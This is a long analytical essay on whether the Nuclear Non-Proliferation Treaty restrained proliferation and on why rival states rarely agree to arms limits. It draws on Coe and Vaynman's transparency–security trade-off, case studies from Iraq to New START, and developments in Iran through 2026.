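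Fuhrmann and Lupu tried to deal with self-selection directly in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), which covers 1970 to 2000. They first used each country's observable characteristics to estimate how likely it was to ratify the treaty. Then they paired country-years (one country in one year) that were very similar, including in this estimated likelihood, except that one country was a member and the other was not. They ran a regression on the matched sample. If the matching worked, the two groups wanted nuclear weapons about equally, and any remaining difference is due to the treaty.

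The difference was large. The estimated probability that a country pursued a nuclear weapon in a given year was 6.65 per cent outside the treaty and 1.14 per cent inside it, almost six times lower. Small annual probabilities add up, as they do with a hazard rate. Over 30 years, the chance that a country would pursue a weapon at least once is:

outside the treaty: 1 − (1 − 0.0665)^30 ≈ 87 per cent

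inside the treaty: 1 − (1 − 0.0114)^30 ≈ 29 per cent

The treaty's strength in Northcott's sense would then be 58 percentage points, a very large effect. But this calculation is only an illustration, because it assumes that every country in a group has the same probability of pursuing a weapon, that the probability stays constant for 30 years, and that each year is independent of the last. In reality, a government that had no interest in a bomb last year probably has none this year. Suppose that one member in ten has an annual probability of 11.4 per cent and the rest have none. The average is still 1.14 per cent, but only about 10 per cent of members would have pursued a weapon after 30 years. The estimate also comes from a matched sample, so it does not describe the typical member. If 29 per cent of all members had pursued a bomb, there would have been dozens of secret programmes, far more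 than anyone has found. These figures also measure only the pursuit of a weapon, which falls far short of acquiring one.

### How far to trust the result

Hidden preferences are the most serious difficulty. Researchers can match countries on what they can measure, such as wealth or past conflicts, but a government that secretly wants a bomb tries to conceal that desire.

A made-up example shows how much self-selection could matter. Suppose the treaty has no effect, so that keen states have a 10 per cent chance of pursuing a weapon each year and indifferent states a 0.5 per cent chance, whether or not they are members. If keen states make up 65 per cent of non-members and 7 per cent of members, the annual probabilities will be about 6.7 per cent outside the treaty and 1.2 per cent inside. These nearly match Fuhrmann and Lupu's figures, although the whole difference in this example comes from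 self-selection.

However, keen states would have to be about nine times as common outside the treaty as inside it, among countries that already looked alike on every variable in the model, which seems like a lot to have missed. Fuhrmann and Lupu's own sensitivity tests similarly showed that an unmeasured factor would have to be quite large to change the direction of the result. A weaker factor could still have made the estimated effect too large, or too small if some states joined as cover for a weapons programme.

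The other objections concern the data. Weapons programmes are secret, so researchers disagree about which countries had one and when each one began and ended. There are so few cases that reclassifying a handful, or moving a disputed date such as India's, can change a study's conclusion.

Bressler still considers this the most credible statistical answer so far, which seems fair. The estimate makes it unlikely that the treaty did nothing, but it is much weaker evidence that the treaty cut the risk by a factor of six. It also cannot show which part of membership mattered, because states that joined came under whatever pressure the great powers were applying to keep them there.

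### Alliance guarantees and superpower collusion

West Germany is the best case for the view that alliances mattered more than the treaty. According to Cameron, who follows the historian Marc Trachtenberg, the Soviet Union threatened West Berlin in 1958 and 1961 largely because it feared a West German bomb. US Secretary of State Dean Rusk thought the Soviets might treat a move towards a West German bomb as a cause for war. By mid-1961 Kennedy was considering a trade in which West Germany would renounce nuclear weapons and the Soviets would guarantee Western rights in Berlin, but his administration was unwilling to confront West Germany, its ally.

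The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 was a less direct way to do this. It banned tests in the atmosphere, which made it much harder for a new state to develop a weapon. Soviet and American officials also reached an understanding around the treaty that West Germany would have less reason to want a bomb if West Berlin was left alone, and would be wise not to build one if it wanted to protect the city. The United States also agreed to keep a large force in West Germany more or less permanently, and any step towards a German bomb would have put that promise at risk.

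All this happened five years before the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which West Germany did not ratify until 1975. The treaty probably did little more in this case than formalize an existing arrangement. Scholars still dispute whether West Germany seriously wanted a bomb, so even the guarantee may have achieved less than it seems.

To make its guarantees credible to its allies, the United States kept expanding and modernising its own nuclear forces. Cameron thinks this reduced the allies' incentive to build nuclear weapons of their own. If so, limiting the number of nuclear states depended partly on more and better weapons in the states that already had them, which is a drawback under other meanings of containment.

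China's nuclear test in October 1964 widened concern about proliferation from Germany to many other countries. The CIA had described China as a country "near the margin of bare subsistence", and if it could build a bomb, many others could too. A committee under Roswell Gilpatric, a former deputy secretary of defence, warned President Lyndon Johnson's administration that if India and Egypt followed, it would be unrealistic to expect Germany and other European countries to hold back. The Soviet Union had similar worries. In 1966 both sides made concessions that cleared the way for the treaty. The Americans quietly dropped their plan for a NATO nuclear fleet with multinational crews, and the Soviets stopped insisting on wording that would have banned the existing arrangement under which allied forces trained to deliver American nuclear weapons.

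In *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, Coe and Vaynman (2015) developed a formal theory of this cooperation. They argue that nuclear restraint can be widespread only if the superpowers work together to coerce some states, as the members of a cartel would. Coercion takes substantial resources, so in their theory the superpowers can sustain it only if most states comply voluntarily because the bargain suits them. They found support for the theory in data on how the superpowers reacted when states failed to join the treaty or broke it. They conclude, contrary to earlier studies, that the arrangement substantially reduced the spread of nuclear weapons.

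If they are right, it makes little sense to ask whether the treaty or the superpowers limited proliferation, since neither could have done so without the other. Bressler finds their account of the Cold War convincing but points out that the treaty outlasted the Cold War. France, China, Argentina and Brazil all joined after it ended, and in 1995 the members extended the treaty indefinitely. *Durable institution under fire?*, an article on how the treaty might fare with several rival great powers, offers one answer. It argues that American leadership was enough to sustain the treaty after the Soviet collapse, for much the same reasons as before.

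### Exporters, inspectors and air strikes

India's nuclear test in 1974 showed that a country outside both alliances could build a bomb, and neither a guarantee from Washington nor an order from Moscow would stop such countries. So the governments that sold nuclear technology drew up a "trigger list" of items that a seller should export only under IAEA safeguards, and formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which set voluntary guidelines for sensitive exports. Members then wrote the guidelines into their own laws. Robichaud thinks these controls held up surprisingly well, even against the smuggling network of the Pakistani weapons scientist A. Q. Khan.

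The slower pace at which new states built the bomb after 1974 fits this explanation. But treaty membership also grew from 46 to 91 states by 1975, and the United States was renewing its guarantees to allies in Europe and Asia, so we cannot tell from the timing alone which of these slowed the spread.

Export controls also depended on the treaty's inspection system. A seller that asks for safeguards needs an agency that can carry them out and a buyer that will let inspectors in. Near-universal membership in the treaty made such requests normal.

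The inspections also failed to detect a secret nuclear weapons programme in Iraq, a member of the treaty. Investigators found it only after the 1991 Gulf War. Bressler writes that Iraq had a complete weapon design and about 36 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium, and that experts later thought it might have been less than a year from a test. If Iraq had not provoked the war by invading Kuwait, it might have become the first state to build a bomb while under the treaty's safeguards.

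The IAEA had been checking whether governments' declarations were correct. Between 1991 and 1993 its board confirmed that the agency should also check whether they were complete, by looking for undeclared material and facilities. In 1997 the board approved the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement that gives inspectors more information and faster access. About 140 states have accepted it. Even so, the agency largely missed a reactor that Syria was building at Al-Kibar, which Israel bombed in 2007.

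Military attacks have a mixed record too. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, but Iraq was close to a weapon ten years later, so the attack at most delayed it. Syria has not built a bomb since the attack on Al-Kibar, although the civil war that began four years later makes it hard to say how much the attack contributed.

Sanctions are harder to judge because when the threat of them works, there are no sanctions to study. Robichaud considers their record mixed in the hard cases, such as Iran and North Korea, but thinks the prospect of sanctions deterred other states. The countries that suffer sanctions are those the threat failed to deter, so studying only them makes sanctions look less effective than they are.

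### Whether the treaty caused restraint or recorded it

Sceptics of the treaty argue that it results from restraint rather than causing it. States sign because they have already decided against a bomb, or because a powerful ally has decided for them. They add that the treaty has no means of enforcement, so it would not restrain a state that believed its survival was in danger. West Germany fits this view well.

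Supporters reply that the treaty gives governments more information about each other's nuclear work. Without inspectors, a country can build a bomb before anyone is sure that it is trying. Little was known outside Iran about its secret nuclear work until it was exposed. IAEA reports from 2003 onward then described much of it in detail, and other governments used such information to justify sanctions. Fear of discovery may also deter a state from starting. Supporters also argue that membership creates domestic allies for the treaty, since the people who run a country's nuclear power stations stand to lose foreign fuel and technology if their government cheats.

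Inspections improve the chance of finding a secret weapons programme, even though, as sceptics point out, great powers also have spies. Intelligence services miss a great deal, as the American misjudgements of France and Israel showed, and inspectors missed secret programmes in Iraq and Syria, so neither can replace the other. Governments also trust a report from an international agency more than an accusation from Washington. In the early 2000s, the Bush administration claimed that Iraq had active weapons programmes. UN inspectors under Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA, correctly reported that they had found no evidence of them.

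Both sides cite North Korea, which sceptics see as proof that a determined state simply leaves the treaty. Christopher Ford, a former American non-proliferation official, recounts that the country gave notice of withdrawal in March 1993, after the discovery that it was hiding work on plutonium. It suspended the withdrawal in June, just before it would have taken effect, and left in January 2003, after American officials confronted it with evidence of secret uranium enrichment. It carried out its first nuclear test in 2006. Inspections had helped expose the programme more than a decade before that test, which gave other governments a long time to act, but they failed to stop it and the treaty had no power to make them succeed.

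The treaty therefore seems to have mattered least where a superpower already controlled the outcome, as in West Germany, and where a government was ready to accept isolation, as in North Korea. The treaty itself probably mattered most in countries between these extremes, which had some interest in a bomb but would give it up if the risk of discovery was high enough. Their motives are also the hardest to document, because a government that quietly drops an idea leaves few records.

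### Iran since June 2025

Iran has tested several parts of this system at once. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found that Iran had broken its safeguards agreement by failing since 2019 to cooperate fully over undeclared nuclear material and activities. Israel began attacking Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States bombed three of them on 22 June. These dates come from the IAEA's latest report, which the Iranian news site Tabnak published in Persian as *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026).

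The board's finding concerned undeclared material at sites that Iran had kept from the inspectors, but critics quoted by SWP complained that the attacks hit declared facilities under safeguards, where the agency had found no sign that Iran was diverting material. The United States and several allies defended the attacks as enforcing the treaty. Many other governments saw them as illegal attacks by two nuclear-armed states on a state without nuclear weapons.

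The attacks also ended most inspections. In July 2025 Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA. A new inspection agreement, signed in Cairo in September, lasted until November, when Iran declared it void. The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026, beginning a war in which nuclear facilities were hit once more, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, reported on 19 November that inspectors had still not returned to the sites bombed in 2025.

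Before the attacks, the IAEA could estimate Iran's stockpile quite precisely. Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) gives the agency's estimate for 13 June 2025 as 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60 per cent, containing about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or more than ten of the IAEA's significant quantities. Nobody outside Iran now knows how much of it survives or where it is. Inspectors have also never seen an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared on 12 June 2025, because the bombing began on the day they were due to visit. This is a large loss of knowledge, though not evidence that Iran is building a weapon. It complicates Robichaud's claim that inspections and the threat of force reinforce each other, because the threat may make a government admit inspectors, but the actual use of force gave Iran a reason to keep them out.

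In September 2026 the IAEA's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council (Weiss, *IAEA unable to verify Iran’s uranium stockpile*, 2026). By October, Iranian members of parliament had registered ten proposals to leave the treaty. In November the head of the parliament's security committee said parliament could pass a withdrawal law quickly once the leadership decided, but the foreign ministry said there had been no such decision (Vesti Kavkaza, *Иран готов выйти из ДНЯО, заявили в парламенте*). On 5 December the foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said that membership "did not protect our programme" and that a change of nuclear doctrine was now a legitimate question (The National, *Iran's Araghchi hints at possible shift in nuclear doctrine*, 2026). He added that Iran remained a member and had not changed its doctrine (Infobae, *El canciller iraní reconoció que en su país “existe un debate”*,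 2026).

Some Iranians think leaving the treaty would be a mistake. The former diplomat Hossein Mousavian, in *نباید در دام ساخت بمب اتمی بیفتیم*, argues that withdrawing and deciding to build a bomb could expose Iran to more attacks before it had a weapon to deter them. Iran would also lose the legal and diplomatic protection that membership still gives it. This resembles Bressler's example of leaders who regret that their country joined but fear the consequences of leaving.

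Iran has stayed in the treaty for almost eighteen months since the first attacks, which is some evidence that leaving has serious drawbacks. But membership restrains a government far less without inspections. A study like Fuhrmann and Lupu's would miss this difference, since it would count Iran in 2026 as a member, just like Switzerland.

### The failed conference and the allies' debates

The treaty's members meet every few years to review it. The conference of April and May 2026 was the third in a row to end without an agreed document. The immediate cause was a dispute over Iran's nuclear programme. The United States wanted a passage on it, Iran refused to be singled out, and the conference president withdrew the draft.

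Many supporters of the treaty had dreaded this outcome before the meeting. In *The NPT at a Crossroads* (Hallberg, Al-Shahristani and colleagues, 2026), a collection from the Pugwash movement of scientists for disarmament, Cesar Jaramillo warned that a third failure would be a dangerous threshold in a crisis of legitimacy. He argues that non-nuclear states have kept their side of the bargain while the nuclear powers have not, and that restraint cannot last forever on those terms. The attacks on Iran and Ukraine make the problem worse, because they suggest that only states with the bomb are safe.

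SWP disagrees. It regards the conferences as a place where governments air grievances over disarmament and regional conflicts, and considers the treaty's strategic core, keeping the number of nuclear states small, much more important to their security. Nearly all governments still share that goal. Even after the talks failed, delegations stressed the treaty's value in their closing statements. Such praise is easy to give. Stronger evidence is that no member has left the treaty since North Korea, and that no American ally is known to have decided to build a bomb.

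SWP is less confident about the conditions that made the core attractive. Russia and China are more willing than the Soviet Union was to tolerate nuclear ambitions in their partners, and to use their own arsenals as a shield for expansion. Other governments are likely to remember Ukraine's example. In 1994 Ukraine gave up the Soviet weapons on its territory and joined the treaty, and Russia promised in the Budapest Memorandum to respect its independence and borders. Russia broke that promise, and some observers now call Ukraine's decision naive. But the memorandum gave Ukraine much weaker protection than West Germany had from the large American force stationed on its soil, so its failure is evidence more about promises between unequal neighbours than about alliances.

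American guarantees have also become less certain. The European Leadership Network (2026) found that many NATO states now consider it logical to discuss a European deterrent because they fear Russia and doubt American support. Politicians in Poland, Finland, Sweden and Germany are asking whether their countries might need nuclear options independent of the United States and France. Several European countries have joined a French initiative for nuclear consultations and joint exercises, although France keeps sole control of its weapons. Public debate about a bomb has grown in South Korea and Japan. The United States now allows South Korea to enrich uranium and reprocess spent fuel for civilian purposes, which would shorten the time it needed to build a bomb. Saudi Arabia has kept open the option of enriching uranium and signed a defence pact with Pakistan in 2025.

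These debates help separate the treaty's effect from that of the guarantees, because the guarantees have weakened while the treaty's wording has not changed. The states talking about a bomb are mainly American allies, which complain less than others about the treaty's unfairness. If disappointment over disarmament were the main danger, the states that complain most should be the ones talking about a bomb. This suggests that, in the allied countries, much of the restraint that people attribute to the treaty came from the guarantee.

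On the other hand, the European countries are only talking. SWP found no evidence that they were making technical preparations for a weapon, and thinks doing so would cause them enormous political damage. Some of that damage would come from the treaty, because a German or Polish bomb would mean breaking it or openly leaving it. It is too early to say whether that will be enough to deter them, since a programme takes years and governments hide the first steps.

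If the great powers do stop supporting the treaty, the statistical results will be a poor guide to what happens next. Fuhrmann and Lupu's data end in 2000. Throughout the period they studied, either both superpowers or the United States alone wanted the treaty to succeed and was willing to make sacrifices for it. Their figure of 1.14 per cent a year describes members of a treaty that had this support, and there are no data on how members behave without that support.

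## Judging when rival states can agree to limit weapons

The United States and the Soviet Union worked together to keep other states from getting nuclear weapons, but they found it much harder to limit their own. This is puzzling, because an arms race is expensive and often leaves both sides about where they started. Rivals who expect that outcome could save money by agreeing not to build the weapons. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, put world military spending in 2016 at $2.7 trillion, about 2.2 per cent of global output.

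Rival states seldom agree to limit weapons. Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, which is less than one a year and only somewhat more than the number of wars between states. Even this count overstates how often rivals agree, because it includes terms that victors imposed on a defeated enemy, such as the Treaty of Versailles.

The usual explanation for why rival states fail to agree on limits is that each fears the other will cheat in secret. Coe and Vaynman consider this incomplete, since a state that means to comply can prove it by allowing inspections. If inspectors could go anywhere at any time, they would discover cheating at once and neither side would need to trust the other. That leaves the question of why states refuse inspections that would save them so much money.

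Coe and Vaynman argue that whether rival states can agree to limit weapons depends on a transparency–security trade-off. Inspections that can prove compliance may also expose a state to attack. For example, an inspector who checks a military base for banned missiles also learns how to attack the base.

### The condition for a deal without inspections

In Coe and Vaynman's model, two states dispute something they could divide. One can arm. The other can watch it, and can respond by attacking, imposing sanctions or building its own weapons. In a deal, the first state does not arm, and the second gives it a larger share of what they dispute. If the second state catches the first cheating, the deal ends.

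Suppose first that there are no inspectors, so the monitoring state relies on spies and satellites. A deal is possible only if:

δ[λ + τ(1−λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ(W − V)

The symbols mean:

- δ is how much a state values the next period compared with this one, on a scale from 0 to 1.
- λ is the chance that one period of secret effort produces the new weapon.
- τ is the chance that the monitoring state detects an effort that has not yet succeeded.
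- S is the surplus, or what the two states together save by having a deal.
- k is the cost of one period of secret effort.
- W is what the arming state could expect once it had the weapon.
- V is what it would get if the deal collapsed before then.

The left side is what a cheat expects to lose. The monitoring state can offer a reward of at most S, because a larger one would leave it worse off than having no deal. The cheat loses this reward if it succeeds in building the new weapon, which then becomes known, or if it fails and the other side notices the attempt. The right side is what the cheat expects to gain, minus the cost of trying.

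In an invented example, the whole dispute is worth 1 in each period and δ is 0.95, so all present and future periods together are worth 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20. A war now would leave the monitoring state with 17 and the arming state with 2, and would destroy the remaining 1, so S is 1 and V is 2. With the new weapon the arming state could expect 6, so W − V is 4. The example also sets λ at 0.1 and k at 0.05.

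expected gain from cheating: −0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1 × 4 = 0.33

expected loss if τ = 0.1: 0.95 × (0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9) × 1 ≈ 0.18

A state does better by cheating, so there is no deal. A deal holds only once τ rises above about 0.275. The monitoring state needs only a slightly better than one in four chance of catching a violation, because a state that cheats risks the whole reward for a one in ten chance of getting the weapon.

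The detection chance the monitoring state needs depends heavily on how fast its rival can arm. If λ doubles to 0.2, it needs a chance of about 0.68. The required chance also depends on how much the weapon matters. If W − V falls from 4 to 3, about 0.16 is enough. A few hidden bombs matter much less when the other side already knows about a hundred, so Coe and Vaynman expect a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons to need less monitoring than a complete ban. Nobody can measure S or W for a real dispute, so the formula is useful mainly for showing whether each factor raises or lowers the detection chance needed.

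### How inspections can wreck a deal

Suppose that τ is only 0.1 without inspections and that inspectors would raise it to 0.5. If inspectors did nothing except catch cheats, the two states would reach a deal. Coe and Vaynman show that without the trade-off, some level of inspection would always support a deal, however tempting it was to cheat.

But the inspectors may also improve the monitoring state's prospects in a war. Call what it could then expect from attacking X. A deal with inspections must meet a second condition:

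1 + δX − k + δ[λW + (1−λ)V] ≤ 1/(1−δ)

The right side is everything the two states have to share. The left side adds up what each could get by abandoning the deal. The monitoring state could use what it had learned to attack in the next period, which is worth δX. The arming state could expel the inspectors and start building the weapon, which is worth the terms after δX. The 1 is the current period, which the two have already divided. If the left side is larger, no division can keep both states in the deal.

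With the same numbers as before, expelling the inspectors and arming is worth 2.23. Suppose that inspections raise X from 17 to 17.5, and that the arming state's own prospects in a war fall by the same amount. The left side is then about 19.86, just under 20, and the deal survives. If X rises to 18, the left side is 20.33 and the deal fails. The limit is about 17.65, so an improvement of less than 4 per cent in one side's prospects would ruin an agreement that benefits both. The margin is small because the imagined war destroys so little, and a more destructive war would leave more room for inspections.

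The online appendix to Coe and Vaynman's *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* finds much the same when both states can arm. A more doubtful assumption is that the two sides know everything about each other except whether one is secretly arming. Real governments may each expect to win an arms race, in which case they may not find acceptable terms even with perfect inspections.

### Iraq's obstruction of inspectors

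After the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations sent inspectors to make sure Iraq gave up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996, although it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. Yet it kept obstructing the inspectors, and in 2003 the United States invaded, largely because it believed Iraq was still hiding weapons. Both governments would have been better off if Iraq had proved it was disarmed and the United States had left it alone.

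American intelligence could not have supported such a deal without inspectors. Iraq concealed most of its biological weapons programme for years, and outsiders learned of it only because Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected after a family dispute. US agencies concluded in 1997, 1999 and 2002 that Iraq was still pursuing banned weapons, though they had almost no direct evidence. They knew that Iraq was good at concealment, so finding nothing did not reassure them.

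Thorough inspections would have put Saddam Hussein's life at risk. The United States was supporting Iraqis who wanted to overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. Saddam's palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them. The Special Security Office both concealed the weapons programmes and protected Saddam, so inspectors could hardly investigate the concealment without learning how he was protected. In principle, a neutral inspector who reported only whether Iraq was complying would have avoided this problem, but after the infiltration Iraq had little reason to trust that any inspector was neutral.

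Coe and Vaynman, who rely heavily on research by the political scientist Gregory Koblentz, report that nearly all the visits Iraq obstructed were to sites of this kind. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether admitting inspectors would endanger the regime. A government that keeps inspectors out of a palace could be hiding weapons or its leader's security arrangements. The second explanation is much more convincing here because the invaders later searched the country and found no such weapons.

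Coe and Vaynman go further and conclude that without the trade-off there would have been no war. That is harder to accept, because American leaders had wanted Saddam gone for years and might have gone to war even if inspectors had reported no weapons. The case also differs from their model, in which both sides know how dangerous inspections are. Most senior American officials did not realise the danger to Iraq and took its resistance as proof that it had something to hide.

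### Why the interwar powers limited battleships

The great powers agreed to limit battleships between the world wars, but not aircraft or armies. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 and the London Naval Treaty of 1930 restricted the size, guns and total tonnage of large warships. Neither treaty provided for inspections, because the signatories thought them unnecessary. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and spies and newspapers could easily follow the work. The British Admiralty accepted that it might miss small violations of the tonnage limits but was confident of noticing large ones.

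Aircraft and armies were much harder to watch. A factory that made airliners could switch to bombers, and a country with conscription could quickly call up trained men. Inspectors could have dealt with this. Allied officials had supervised Germany's disarmament after 1919, and even the French, who tended to be strict, admitted that the supervision had worked.

But Britain would not accept inspectors itself. Its stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low, and it was safe only as long as other countries did not know. The minister in charge of the navy worried about revealing the "bareness of the cupboard". France in particular might have stopped believing Britain's promise to defend it against Germany. The United States similarly worried about what Japan would learn of American defences in the Philippines.

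Coe and Vaynman found little support in the conference records and British cabinet papers for a rival explanation, that governments wanted to limit offensive weapons and leave defensive ones alone. Each country argued that the weapons it relied on most were defensive, and the countries never agreed on a definition.

The naval treaties held down spending on large warships for more than a decade, but the powers went on building other weapons. Governments had limited the weapons that were easiest to count, which were not necessarily the most dangerous. Political changes in Germany and Japan later led those countries to abandon the limits.

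### American and Soviet limits during the Cold War

Both superpowers understood the trade-off early. In a 1951 estimate, the CIA noted that more thorough inspections would make it harder for the Soviets to hide weapons but would also reveal more American secrets. In 1959 the Soviet Union told the United Nations much the same about its own secrets.

The Soviet Union usually refused inspections on its territory, but in 1959 it accepted them in Antarctica, where it had few military secrets to expose. This suggests that ideology or habit alone does not explain its refusals. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 also fits the theory. Earthquake sensors could not always distinguish an underground nuclear test from an earthquake, and the two sides could not agree on how many inspections to allow. So they banned tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, but not underground.

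Coe and Vaynman test their theory more closely by comparing two similar negotiations over long-range missiles. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on missiles and bombers, with extensive inspections. The Soviets rejected the inspections, and American officials privately concluded that the United States could not have accepted them either. Eight years later, the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks produced SALT I, which had no inspections. Coe and Vaynman argue that by then satellites had become good enough to monitor Soviet launchers. Satellites could not reliably count the missiles, so the negotiators limited launchers.

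A second comparison concerns medium-range missiles, which satellites alone were not enough to monitor because the missiles were small enough to travel on vehicles and could move at night. In the early 1980s the United States demanded inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realised that it did not want Soviet inspectors in its own most sensitive factories. Later in the decade its negotiators proposed that inspectors watch a single production site, using a sensor that could show whether a missile leaving the factory was a banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones. By then Soviet leaders suspected that their generals opposed inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence. The two sides signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in December 1987 and eliminated a whole class of missiles.

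These agreements also depended heavily on chance. Missiles in fixed silos happened to be visible from space at a time when both countries had satellites to look for them. Agreeing on a limit also did not guarantee that it would achieve much. SALT I capped launchers, but the world's stock of warheads kept growing until 1986.

### What the case evidence can establish

The three arms races are important cases because they account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over the past two centuries, but the trade-off did not necessarily cause all of that spending. Coe and Vaynman chose the races for variety, not at random, and from the many Cold War negotiations they picked pairs that ended differently.

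The private records are good evidence that officials really worried about inspections. Public statements are weaker evidence, because a government can use fear of spying as an excuse. The United States sometimes proposed inspections that it would not have accepted itself, expecting the Soviets to refuse and look bad. Few internal Soviet records are available, so memoirs and public positions supply much of the evidence on the Soviet side.

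The two negotiations involved the same rivals and similar weapons, but other conditions changed between them. In 1964 the Soviet Union had fewer missiles than the United States, and a freeze would have kept it behind. By the time of SALT I it had roughly caught up. Better satellites and a more even balance could each explain why the second attempt succeeded. The cases show that the trade-off exists and that governments acted on it, but we can't infer from them how many of the failed negotiations would have succeeded without it.

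### Weapons that resemble civilian technology

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) ask why the trade-off is worse for some weapons than for others. Almost all military technology has civilian uses, so they argue that two more specific features matter. The first is how easily an outsider can distinguish the military version from the civilian one, since inspectors have to look more closely when the difference is less visible. The second is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology, since inspectors will see more unrelated secrets when it is widely used.

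| Military use easy to distinguish? | Widely used? | Example | Prospects for agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Long-range missiles since about 1970 | Best |
| No | No | Production of nuclear material | Possible with close inspections |
| Yes | Yes | Warships | Possible by watching from outside or with restricted inspections |
| No | Yes | Cyber weapons, drones, satellites since about 1970 | Very poor |

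Vaynman and Volpe call the last combination a "dead zone". They classified 24 military technologies and found almost no agreements in the dead zone. The exception was the ban on biological weapons, which had serious verification problems.

Space weapons show how a technology can enter the dead zone. In the 1960s satellites did only a few jobs, and American intelligence could tell a scientific satellite from a weapon fairly well. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which banned nuclear weapons in orbit, therefore needed no inspections. By the late 1970s a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it, and armies and businesses had come to depend on satellites for many purposes. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989. The Soviets wanted the ban to cover the Space Shuttle, which the Americans insisted was civilian. In 1984 the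 Reagan administration told Congress that a complete ban could not be verified and that inspections would reveal too much.

The same theory gives another explanation for SALT I. In 1962 American intelligence reported that the Soviet space programme and missile force shared boosters and launch sites. By 1971 the missiles were in underground silos, and the space rockets were larger and had their own sites. Vaynman and Volpe say this change had little to do with better American satellites, whereas Vaynman and Coe, in an earlier article, gave the satellites most of the credit. Both the change and the satellites probably helped, and a single pair of negotiations is not enough to separate their effects.

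Another weakness is that Vaynman and Volpe classified the technologies as well as building the theory. In their classification, rockets and satellites change category around 1970, close to when the prospects for agreement changed. The intelligence reports give some independent support for this timing. Governments may also avoid limits on drones and cyber weapons simply because these weapons are useful and still improving.

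Vaynman and Volpe expect military artificial intelligence to fall into the dead zone as well. Its purpose may be visible only in the code, and it will probably be part of so many other systems that no state will want to show it to a rival. They suggest that governments try to restrict how others use such technology instead of whether they possess it. But governments would discover a violation only after it had done some damage.

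### Political upheaval as an opening for agreement

Weapons and inspection methods change slowly, so they do not fully explain why rivals reach an agreement in one year and not another. Vaynman (2026) argues that domestic upheaval, such as a new leader, a reshuffled cabinet or mass protest, can make an agreement more likely because it makes rivals less sure what to expect, even if nobody knows whether the change is for the better.

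Rival states can agree to limit weapons in two situations. States that already trust each other may have relied on informal restraint, and when one becomes less predictable, they hedge by writing the rules down, with light monitoring. States that expect each other to cheat normally sign nothing. If upheaval gives one of them reason to think the other might now comply, it may risk an agreement, but only with intrusive inspections.

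An invented example shows why the second route needs both the doubt and the inspections. Suppose an agreement is worth 1 if the rival keeps it and −3 if the rival cheats, and inspections reduce the loss from cheating to 0.5.

| Chance that the rival complies | Value without inspections | Value with inspections |
|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | −2.6 | −0.35 |
| 50 per cent | −1.0 | +0.25 |

A state that is nearly certain its rival will cheat should refuse an agreement with or without inspections. If it thinks cheating is as likely as not, it should accept an agreement with inspections, even though it has no particular reason to trust its rival.

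Vaynman opens her book with the INF Treaty. In September 1987 Ronald Reagan's advisers met him in a Miami hotel and argued about whether the new Soviet leaders meant to cooperate. In Moscow, Mikhail Gorbachev's advisers had been trying to work out what Reagan's falling popularity and a scandal over secret arms sales to Iran would mean for American policy. Vaynman thinks these doubts probably helped produce the treaty.

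The same treaty therefore supports two theories, one about safer inspections and the other about political change. Both may be right, since Gorbachev's arrival could have led Soviet leaders to reconsider the danger of inspections. But political change is so common that some precedes almost any agreement, so individual examples prove little. Vaynman also concludes from data on many agreements that upheaval makes them more likely on average. It can also destroy existing agreements, as happened with the naval treaties.

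### The end of New START

The United States and Russia signed New START in 2010. It limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and included on-site inspections, according to VietNamNet's *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm trong kiểm soát*. Its expiry on 5 February 2026 ended more than half a century of mutual limits on the two largest arsenals, Tuổi Trẻ reports in *Nga cảnh báo thế giới bước vào thời kỳ nguy hiểm*. The two countries hold about 87 per cent of the world's nuclear weapons.

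The inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic, well before the treaty ended, and never resumed. In 2023 Russia suspended its participation in the treaty, though it said it would keep to the limits. President Vladimir Putin complained that the West wanted to inspect Russian bases while helping Ukraine to attack them. His complaint may have been partly an excuse, but it expresses the fear that Coe and Vaynman's model describes.

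The trade-off explains the loss of the inspections better than the loss of the limits. In September 2025, more than four months before the treaty expired, Putin offered to keep to its warhead limits for a year after expiry if the United States did the same. Like SALT I, this deal would have had no inspections. It would have been harder to monitor than SALT I, because satellites can count silos but not the warheads inside each missile. But monitoring does not seem to have been the main American objection. Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reported in August that Washington wanted a better agreement that included China. The model has only two states, so it leaves out the possibility that a government refuses limits with one rival because it is worried about another.

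China has rejected three-way talks with the United States and Russia since 2019. Its foreign ministry calls the idea unreasonable and unrealistic because China's arsenal is much smaller than the other two, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Face à Trump et Poutine, Xi Jinping réclame la destruction totale* (2026). China proposes instead that the nuclear powers promise not to use nuclear weapons first. Russia wants any future talks to take account of British and French weapons, while France has announced that it will stop publishing the size of its arsenal.

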